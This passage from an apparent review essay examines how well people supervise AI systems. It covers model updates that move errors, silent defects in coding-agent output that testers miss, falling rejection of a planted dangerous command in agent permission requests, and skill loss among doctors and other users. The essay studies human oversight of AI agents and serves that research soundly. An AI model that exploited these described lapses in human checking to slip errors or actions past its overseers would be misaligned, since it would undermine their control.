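A single obvious mistake may not put people off an AI's advice for long. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) looks at cases where an AI contradicted people who were almost certain of their answer and who then barely changed it. On the next task, they revised their answer in 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.0 percent otherwise. But most of that gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between people and tasks. Perhaps many of those who dismissed the AI's apparent mistake seldom revise their answers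 anyway.

### Updates that move the errors

A software update recreates the chess experiment outside the laboratory. A user learns where an assistant tends to fail and checks its work there. The developer then replaces the model with one that fails in different places.

In an early account of the problem, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The AI is right 95 percent of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98 percent of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. If the doctor keeps trusting it with those patients, she may make worse decisions even though the AI is more accurate overall.

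In one experiment, paid online workers played a game in which an AI judged whether objects were defective. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares. Workers could accept its verdict, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed and gain nothing. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85 percent. Workers earned more than they would have with the old AI if the update only removed errors, but less if it also introduced new ones, because they had to learn the pattern again.

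The payments show how this can happen. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, the AI initially gets all of them wrong, and an experienced worker accepts its verdict on everything else. After the update, the AI makes 15 errors per 100 objects, but the worker hasn't yet changed habits.

| | AI's errors | Errors the worker catches | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20 | 20 | $3.20 |
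| Update that only removes errors | 15 | 15 | $3.20 |
| Update that moves all the errors elsewhere | 15 | 0 | $0.20 |

In the last row, the catch rate falls from 100 percent to zero, although the AI is better and the worker is as careful as before. A newcomer who accepted every verdict would earn $1.00, five times as much as the experienced worker. This resembles the aftereffect of prism glasses, where a habit that used to prevent errors starts to cause them. The worker misses the AI's errors because they are checking in the wrong place.

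To measure how well an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues calculate the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. In one test with simple statistical models that predicted deaths in hospital, this share was only 40 percent, even though the new model was better overall.

Newer work finds the same problem in language models. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared older and newer versions of small open models. In the five main pairs, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but every newer version got some questions wrong that the older one had answered correctly. In one pair, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer one chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the older models solved 121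 to 296, depending on the pair, and the newer versions failed on 17 to 40 of those.

Sheng and Lu found that when an update turned correct multiple-choice answers into wrong ones, they tended to be answers the older model had been less sure of. The older model's confidence was a much poorer guide to which programming answers an update would break, and no other warning sign worked for every task and update.

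Updates to commercial models can also introduce new errors. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models judge how well passages answered search queries, using the same instructions each time. Google's Gemini Flash Lite 3.5 agreed more closely with human judges than version 3.1 did, but it got 5.7 percent of cases wrong that the older version had got right. Some updates reduced agreement overall. On one set of queries, exact agreement fell from 55.8 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 35.6 percent with GPT-5 Mini.

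An update is harder to notice than the change in the chess experiment. The chess adviser went from mostly right to mostly wrong, and players who lost points on most moves had good reason to suspect a problem. After a typical update, an assistant is right at least about as often as before, so the user can't detect the change from a general impression of its accuracy. The user also has to learn something more specific than to trust it less. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that the problem is worst for people who know the old version well and are confident in it, and that their performance recovers only as they gradually relearn what to expect. In the game, workers saw a result after every round, which helped them relearn. Someone whose assistant drafts reports or gives advice may get no such result, and is then in a position closer to that of the students who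 didn't learn the answers.

People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), a study of 280 people, participants corrected a software agent as it collected coloured balls on a grid, then decided whether to accept an updated version. The researchers told them that updates could make the agent worse. Participants who saw the old and new versions side by side on the grid where they had just corrected the agent recognised updates that made it worse overall only 42.0 percent of the time. Others saw the two versions on the grid where their scores differed most, and recognised harmful updates 72.7 percent of the time.

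Participants in the first group were good at judging whether the agent had improved on the grid in front of them, so they weren't necessarily careless. But an update can improve the agent there and make it worse elsewhere. A user who tries a new version of an assistant on a familiar request may likewise miss that it has become worse at others.

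## Programmers checking a coding agent

Programmers can check an AI's work by running the code, while someone asking a chatbot for advice often has no similar test. But code can run, pass its tests and still be wrong. Programmers who use a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, are also checking code they didn't write and may not have watched being written.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch a coding agent's errors. The 36 participants, most of whom rated themselves intermediate Python programmers, did six short tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third.

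Each solution had to pass a set of automated checks before participants could hand it in. The checks caught the visible failures, which came with a comment describing what was wrong, but not the silent defects. All participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that code could pass them and still break a requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

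### A refund that the agent ignored

One task was to work out each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The code should have added the charges, subtracted the refunds and ignored the cancellations. The agent's code ignored the refunds as well. The table uses made-up amounts to show why many tests wouldn't expose this error.

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
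|---|---|---|
| A charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| A charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| A charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Nine of the 12 people who got this defect fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a defect in code that merged overlapping class times. The code also merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. People were nearly as confident about the class times (an average of 4.1 out of 5) as about the refunds (4.5). For the other four tasks, between 25 and 50 percent of people fixed the defect.

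Across all six tasks, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5. Participants who had fixed the defect were only slightly more confident, by an average of 0.2 points in the first round and 0.3 in the second, so confidence was a very weak indicator of whether the code was right.

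A larger experiment, reported in Kaufman and Murali's *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), found the same thing. In it, 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about how a piece of code behaves. They correctly judged 74 percent of the correct assertions and 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If each judgement was a choice between right and wrong, these rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3. This means the programmers were poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards accepting them.

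People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves on average 0.9 points more thorough on the one they caught. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking.

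### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each person got. The table covers the 43 silent defects that remained in the code.

| How far the person got | Defects left in |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
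| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it successfully | 4 |

The six people in the first row hardly checked the agent's work. The five in the fourth row had the wrong output in front of them but either didn't notice the problem or lacked the skill to interpret it. The 23 in the second row are harder to place among the three ways of missing an error. They checked, often by asking the agent to check its own work, but didn't ask what in particular could be wrong. Some may not have bothered, and others may not have known what to test. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, and another understood the expected output but not all of the code.

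More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though these percentages are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents wasn't reliably related to success. Frequent users should have done worse if months of using agents had made them much worse at noticing errors, or better if it had taught them where agents go wrong. But with only 36 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, and habits formed with someone's usual assistant may not carry over to an unfamiliar one.

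Usage records also link success to knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An AI model read the transcripts and rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, 4 percent of novices' sessions and 15 percent of experts' sessions still ended in verified success.

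However, the model rated expertise partly by whether users corrected the agent, so the rating depends in part on how the session went. Passing tests could also count as verification. The code that ignored refunds passed its tests, so a session that produced it could have counted as a verified success.

### Better checks in the second round

Participants saw the results for their first three solutions before they started the second round. They resolved 27.8 percent of silent defects in the first round (10 of 36) and 51.4 percent in the second (18 of 35). Seeing their results may have helped, as with the students who learned whether an adviser had been right. But everyone saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

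People went beyond the required checks in about 92 percent of cases in both rounds. But in the second round they produced evidence of the defect in 20 cases, up from 15, and recognised what it meant in 19 of those 20, up from 11 of 15. A shift in criterion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people had to find and fix the fault, which they couldn't have done through suspicion alone. Suspicion may have made them look harder, though. One participant, who had been sure of all three first-round solutions, concluded from the results that the tasks might contain a trap.

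That makes it hard to say how long the improvement would last at work. Someone who suspects a trap in an experiment has reason to keep looking for one. The agent's correct, silently faulty and visibly faulty code also came in the same order in both rounds, so an alert participant could have guessed which task to worry about. Even so, average confidence on the tasks with silent defects barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

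### One correct task after a visible failure

A visible failure seemed to make participants more vigilant, but only briefly. They resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50 percent) when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when one correct task came in between.

Those 11 tasks came from six people, and the 24 tasks came from 12 others. If the six were weaker programmers, that alone could explain much of the gap. The silent defect also always came in their last task of the round, when they may have been tired. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046), and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

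The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The overall success rate for silent defects that came after a visible failure was 40 percent, or 14 of 35, but the two groups' successes add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the group of six, their rate doubles to 18 percent.

The overall rate for silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round was about the same, at 38.9 percent. This is a poor baseline because half of those cases were in the second round, after participants had encountered a visible failure in the first.

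If the effect is real, it resembles the flight simulator result, where a period of manual control reduced complacency only temporarily. It would also be hard to justify as a sensible way to save effort, because one correct answer from an agent that has just visibly failed is weak evidence that it has stopped making mistakes.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Dissanayake and colleagues observed people for a single session, so their experiment can't show how supervision changes over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this using records from Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

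Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions behind them interrupted about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent, where a turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users don't necessarily supervise the agent less well than new users do.

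Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers start supervising an agent when they configure it and plan the work, well before there is any code to review. Counting approvals therefore leaves out this early supervision.

The second half is harder to support, because the logs record interruptions but not the errors that warranted them. Suppose a new user's agent goes wrong in 6 turns out of 100, and the user stops it in 5 of them. Later the same user gives it harder work, and it goes wrong in 18 turns out of 100, of which the user stops 9. The interruption rate has nearly doubled, but the share of errors the user catches has fallen from 83 to 50 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

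Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The log also does not show errors that nobody notices, so if a user accepted the code that ignored refunds, the session would look like one in which everything went well.

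Some of the change may also come from who kept using Claude Code, since people who gave up after 20 sessions can't appear among the users with 750.

### A planted command

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later Anthropic study that used planted errors so that researchers could count the ones testers missed. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

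This comes closer than the usage logs to showing that people miss more errors the longer they use an agent. But it covers one session, not months, and tiredness or the rarity of dangerous requests could explain the decline as well as habit could. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment at random. If the vendor didn't, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. And Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. That check became the default on several plans in August 2026, so the February figures reflect habits formed under a different default.

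The same announcement contains some evidence that people check the agent's work when they think it matters. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. However, a user may reject a plan because they have changed their mind rather than because they have found a mistake in it.

In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests, sometimes because they were in a hurry. Approval rates can therefore rise because of habit or time pressure as well as growing trust.

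### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found no clear sign that experienced users make up for approving more by checking more elsewhere. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent said this, but the difference isn't reliable.

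Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they didn't report using more safeguards to compensate. This counts against the more optimistic reading of Anthropic's logs, although 57 percent of the developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The developers reported their own habits, and a survey can't measure what they missed, though about half said they found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

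Records of code reviews leave a similar gap. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that the 400 reviewers from the first section approved AI-written code more often as they gained experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from about 38 to 29 percent between January and June 2025, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

They also found that comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 percent between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, which they see as a sign of less careful inspection. That is plausible, but reviewers would also have had less to comment on if the agents' code had improved.

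There is decent evidence that experienced users supervise agents differently. It is still unknown whether they miss more errors than they used to, because none of the field data include a count of missed errors.

### A skill that never formed

In the coding-agent experiment, better programmers caught more defects. If using AI keeps people from becoming better programmers, it could lower the share of defects they catch years later, even if they stay as attentive as ever. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the first step, whether using AI hinders learning, in a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior.

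None of the engineers had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of them had access to an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution, and the other half worked without AI. Then, without AI, everyone took a quiz on concepts, reading code and finding errors in code.

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference wasn't reliable. The AI group was furthest behind on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill that someone checking an agent's code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the engineers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them on their own. The breakdown by question type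 wasn't part of the original analysis plan, so it is weaker evidence than the gap in overall scores.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent, nearly as high as the group without AI. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway.

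At least one trial has found a benefit rather than harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had been given access to an assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. So an assistant can apparently help or hinder learning, perhaps depending on whether people ask it for explanations or for finished work.

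Shen and Tamkin quizzed people on their knowledge of Trio straight after the tasks, but didn't test whether they would catch a fault in an agent's code. The trial also can't show that AI makes people lose a skill, since nobody knew Trio to begin with. An engineer who never learned to debug Trio code may miss as many errors in the first month as in the twelfth, in which case a manager looking for a decline wouldn't find one. The manager would have to compare the engineer with someone who learned the library without AI to tell that the skill never formed, and with the engineer's own earlier unaided work to tell that it was lost.

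## Judging without AI after a period of using it

Switching the AI off doesn't by itself show whether someone has lost a skill. A user who catches fewer mistakes without the assistant than with it may have become dependent, but they may also only be missing a useful tool, as Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*. People who are used to a calculator do sums more slowly without it, whether or not it has made them worse at arithmetic.

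To find out whether using AI has changed a person, researchers have to compare them with similar people who have a different history. Those people might have done the same work without AI, or with another kind of AI. The effect of the history is then

effect = U(history with AI) − U(other history)

where U is average unaided performance, measured with the AI off for everyone. Comparing people only with their own earlier scores isn't enough, because they also change through practice, forgetting and tiredness.

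Suppose a reviewer finds 85 of 100 planted faults with an AI's help and 60 without it. The table shows three possible explanations.

| | Reviewer before using AI | Reviewer now, AI off | Similar colleague who never used AI, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tool is missing | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The reviewer lost skill | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| The reviewer's skill didn't grow | 60 | 60 | 70 |

The reviewer finds 25 fewer faults with the AI off in every row, so that drop can't be used to choose between the explanations. A before-and-after comparison would miss the skill that didn't grow, as it would for the engineers learning Trio. It can also suggest a loss that AI didn't cause. If the colleague had also gone from finding 70 faults to finding 60, that would probably mean the faults had become harder to find.

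### Colonoscopies on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres belonged to a trial that turned the AI on for some days and off for others, so doctors who had begun using it still did many procedures without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In about three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 percent). In the three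 months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 procedures they did without AI (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. All four centres introduced the system within three weeks of each other, so no group of doctors worked without it over the same months for comparison. The patients also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Nobody knows how many of these people had adenomas. The detection rate is the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, so it falls if fewer patients have one as well as if doctors miss more.

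In the 734 procedures that doctors did with AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent, lower than the 28.4 percent they had found without AI a few months earlier. The same device had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial, and a similar gain would have taken them to about 34 percent. Something seems to have lowered detection in the procedures with AI as well. The patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have lost skill or care that the AI only partly made up for. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that some trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials did worse than usual when working without it.

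The fall also varied widely between centres. The centre with the highest starting rate dropped from 39.7 to 27.6 percent, while the one with the lowest dropped only from 21.7 to 20.9 percent. An unusually high rate tends to come down by chance, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Without the top centre, the overall rate falls from 24.7 to 20.2 percent, and by a rough calculation that drop is no longer reliable. It isn't fair to discard the most striking centre after seeing the results, but a finding that depends so much on one centre needs to be replicated.

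Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, criticises the study for not explaining in detail how patients were selected. She also notes that it lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which matters because the centres were handling far more patients and doctors who hurry find less. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

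In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have redirected their effort. If an AI reliably points out growths, a doctor may spend less time scanning each image and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if doctors don't keep up the skills they need when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials still have to test whether the effect is real.

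The word "deskilling" in the title may be wrong even if the AI did cause the fall. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time wasn't responsible because the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. That argument counts just as much against a loss of skill through AI. It seems more likely that the doctors looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such a system become less motivated and less focused without it. They also cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, but this would explain the Polish result only if the habit continued when the AI was off.

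### A trial that found no lasting loss

A later Norwegian trial tested for the same effect after doctors had stopped using AI altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is quicker to record than an adenoma because no laboratory has to examine the tissue.

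| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did reliably better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the period with AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The ratio in Poland was about 0.7, so a loss that large looks unlikely among these doctors, at least on this measure.

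The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may disappear once people stop using the system. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI much, since they found no more polyps with it. If so, their results are weak evidence about doctors who do depend on it.

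The less experienced doctors raise a different problem because they were still learning. On average, 17 months passed between their procedures in the first phase and those in the last, and they might have improved more in that time without AI, like the reviewer whose skill didn't grow. The trial had no comparison group that could show this. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures each in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI also didn't decline, but they say it is hard to interpret for the same reason.

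The Norwegian trial is evidence against a lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out that doctors who use AI on some days look less carefully on days without it. That would matter in any hospital where the system sometimes fails.

### Judging news over four weeks

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people judged news without AI, both right after using it and two weeks later. Sixty-seven people took part in three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, they first judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

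The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The table shows how unaided accuracy changed between the first session and the last.

| Unaided judgements | Change from week 0 to week 4 | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the session | −6.8 points | No |
| At the end of the session, after the chatbot | −15.3 points | Yes |

The first row is the better test of a lasting loss, because people hadn't used this chatbot for two weeks when each later session began. Their accuracy then was slightly higher in week 2 than in week 0 and lower in week 4, and both changes could be due to chance. Only the judgements people made straight after talking to the chatbot got reliably worse. Rani and colleagues attribute this at least partly to short-term dependence or mental tiredness, from which people recovered between sessions.

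Unaided accuracy fell by 15 points from the end of the first session, when people had already talked to the chatbot about four items. The change from before they had used it at all was 6.8 points, an unreliable result. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, an article by Conner-Simons from MIT, where the researchers work, wrongly describes the 15-point fall as "compared to before the study started".

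People may not have declined more at the end of sessions than at the start. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, based on a rough calculation from the published statistics that treats the declines as independent. The data therefore fit either a short-lived effect of the chatbot or a similar, modest decline at both the start and the end.

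The decline at the end of sessions came almost entirely from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had only become more willing to believe what they saw, they should have accepted more real items too. They didn't, so they probably became worse at telling real from fake, unless they were already accepting nearly all the real items.

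The study had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. People may have grown bored by the third 40-minute session. The comparison also uses only 49 news items, and each person saw only a handful, so some of the change may depend on which items they saw.

Rani and colleagues also used participants' comments to sort them into five types, including 14 people who seemed to become dependent on the chatbot. However, they quote the same remarks by one participant as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism, so the types don't help much in deciding what caused the decline.

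### Fifteen minutes of help

Randomised experiments provide the comparison group that the colonoscopy and news studies lacked. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 participants in total. Two used fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, and one used reading comprehension questions. About half of the participants could ask an AI in a sidebar for help. The AI already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

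| Final three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are reliable except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure everyone could handle basic fractions. But people with AI could pass that test by copying answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

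In each experiment, roughly half of the shortfall in solved problems came from people skipping more of them. In the reading experiment, for example, people who had used AI solved 13 percentage points fewer problems and skipped 7 points more. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, and someone whose job depends on the answer might try harder. But plenty of routine checking at work has no immediate reward either.

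The people without AI had also just worked through a series of similar problems themselves, and they saw the correct solution whenever they got one wrong. Their advantage could therefore come from practice the AI group missed, rather than from any ability it lost. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who get instant answers come to expect them, so working alone feels harder than it did before. The experiments didn't measure that expectation.

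How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the 77 percent solved by the group without AI. But people chose how to use it. The few who had access and said they never used it solved 89 percent. An AI they didn't use can't explain why they did better than the group without one, so they were probably more capable or more motivated to begin with, even though the short test beforehand didn't show a reliable difference.

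Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts. Because the AI gave correct answers, the experiments also can't show whether people became worse at noticing its mistakes. The result on skipping is still relevant to oversight, since a person who gives up sooner on a problem may also give up sooner on checking an AI's answer, and so miss errors.

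The main result of a widely cited field experiment in high schools is less certain than it first seemed. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, and gave others a version that offered hints instead of solutions. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) cites the main result, that students with unrestricted access later scored 17 percent lower than other students in an exam without AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data. Bastani and colleagues had assigned whole classrooms to each version, and there were only 44 classrooms in total, so the usual statistical methods make the result look more precise than it is. After correcting for this, the estimated effect of unrestricted access ranges from a loss of 12.4 points out of 100 to a gain of 1.5.

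The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 36 points, but the students who used it did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. Even a very large improvement with AI may therefore have no measurable effect, good or bad, on performance without it a few minutes later.

### Repeating an AI's mistakes

People can also carry an AI's errors into their own work. In the experiments in Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), volunteers did a simulated medical classification task with an AI that made a systematic error, and they kept making the same error after the AI was gone.

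Vicente and colleagues (2025) then tested the same idea with 86 medical students, in a study that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe. The students classified samples made up of dark and light cells, one group with an AI and the other alone. The AI was right about most samples but consistently wrong about those with a 40/60 mix of the two. Afterwards, both groups classified samples without AI.

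| Samples classified without AI | Students who had used the AI | Students who had worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| 40/60 mix, wrong answers | 26% | 1% |
| 50/50 mix, answers that fit the AI's error | 76% | 39% |
| Other samples, wrong answers | About 0% | About 2% |

The students hadn't seen the evenly mixed samples before, so they weren't just recalling the AI's answers. They seem to have learned something like its rule, but they didn't adopt it completely, because they still classified about three quarters of the 40/60 samples correctly. These averages don't show whether a few students adopted the whole error or many adopted a little of it. The published significance tests treated every answer as independent, although each student gave many, so they overstate how certain the results are. Even so, the 25-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

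Prism wearers overcorrect for the distortion once they take the glasses off, whereas the students reproduced the AI's bias after they stopped using it.

The same kind of learning can lead to both outcomes, depending on what a person compares themselves with. Prism wearers correct towards a lamp they can see. Students who trust an AI may correct towards its answer. Suppose that a sample is really positive if more than 50 percent of its cells are dark, but the AI in effect draws the line at 38 percent. A student starts with a line at 50 percent, and each time they disagree with the AI, they move it a fifth of the way towards the AI's:

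new line = old line + 0.2 × (38 − old line)

The student's cutoff for calling a sample positive moves to 47.6 percent dark cells, then to 45.7, and after ten such corrections it is at 39.3. The student now calls a sample with 40 percent dark cells positive and will keep doing so without the AI. This is only an illustration, and judging by their answers, most of the students didn't shift their cutoff that far.

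A person who has learned an error from an AI will have trouble noticing it. The AI's wrong answers look right to the student whose line is at 39.3 percent, however carefully the student examines the sample. Of the three ways of missing an error, this is a lack of skill, because the student has learned to expect the wrong answer. A test with the AI switched off would reveal the problem only if someone else supplied the correct answers. Asking a colleague who had trained with the same AI might not help.

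Telling such students whether their diagnoses were right could help them when they later work without AI. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) compared ways of presenting AI advice to medical students in another simulated diagnosis task, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed. Some cases depended on a diagnostic rule that the students didn't know. When they later worked without AI, students who had been told after each case whether they and the AI were right got 55.8 percent of those cases right. The figure was 48.0 percent for students who had seen only the AI's advice and 46.2 percent for students who had also seen its confidence.

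Cabitza and Vicente interpret this as learning, but the students may just have become more willing to answer "positive", which was the correct answer to every one of those cases. The group with feedback also did somewhat worse on cases that depended on rules they knew, and all three groups got about 65 or 66 percent right overall. The study therefore doesn't show that feedback made the students better at diagnosis, and it didn't test whether feedback prevents people from inheriting an error.

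### Practice with AI that improved later work

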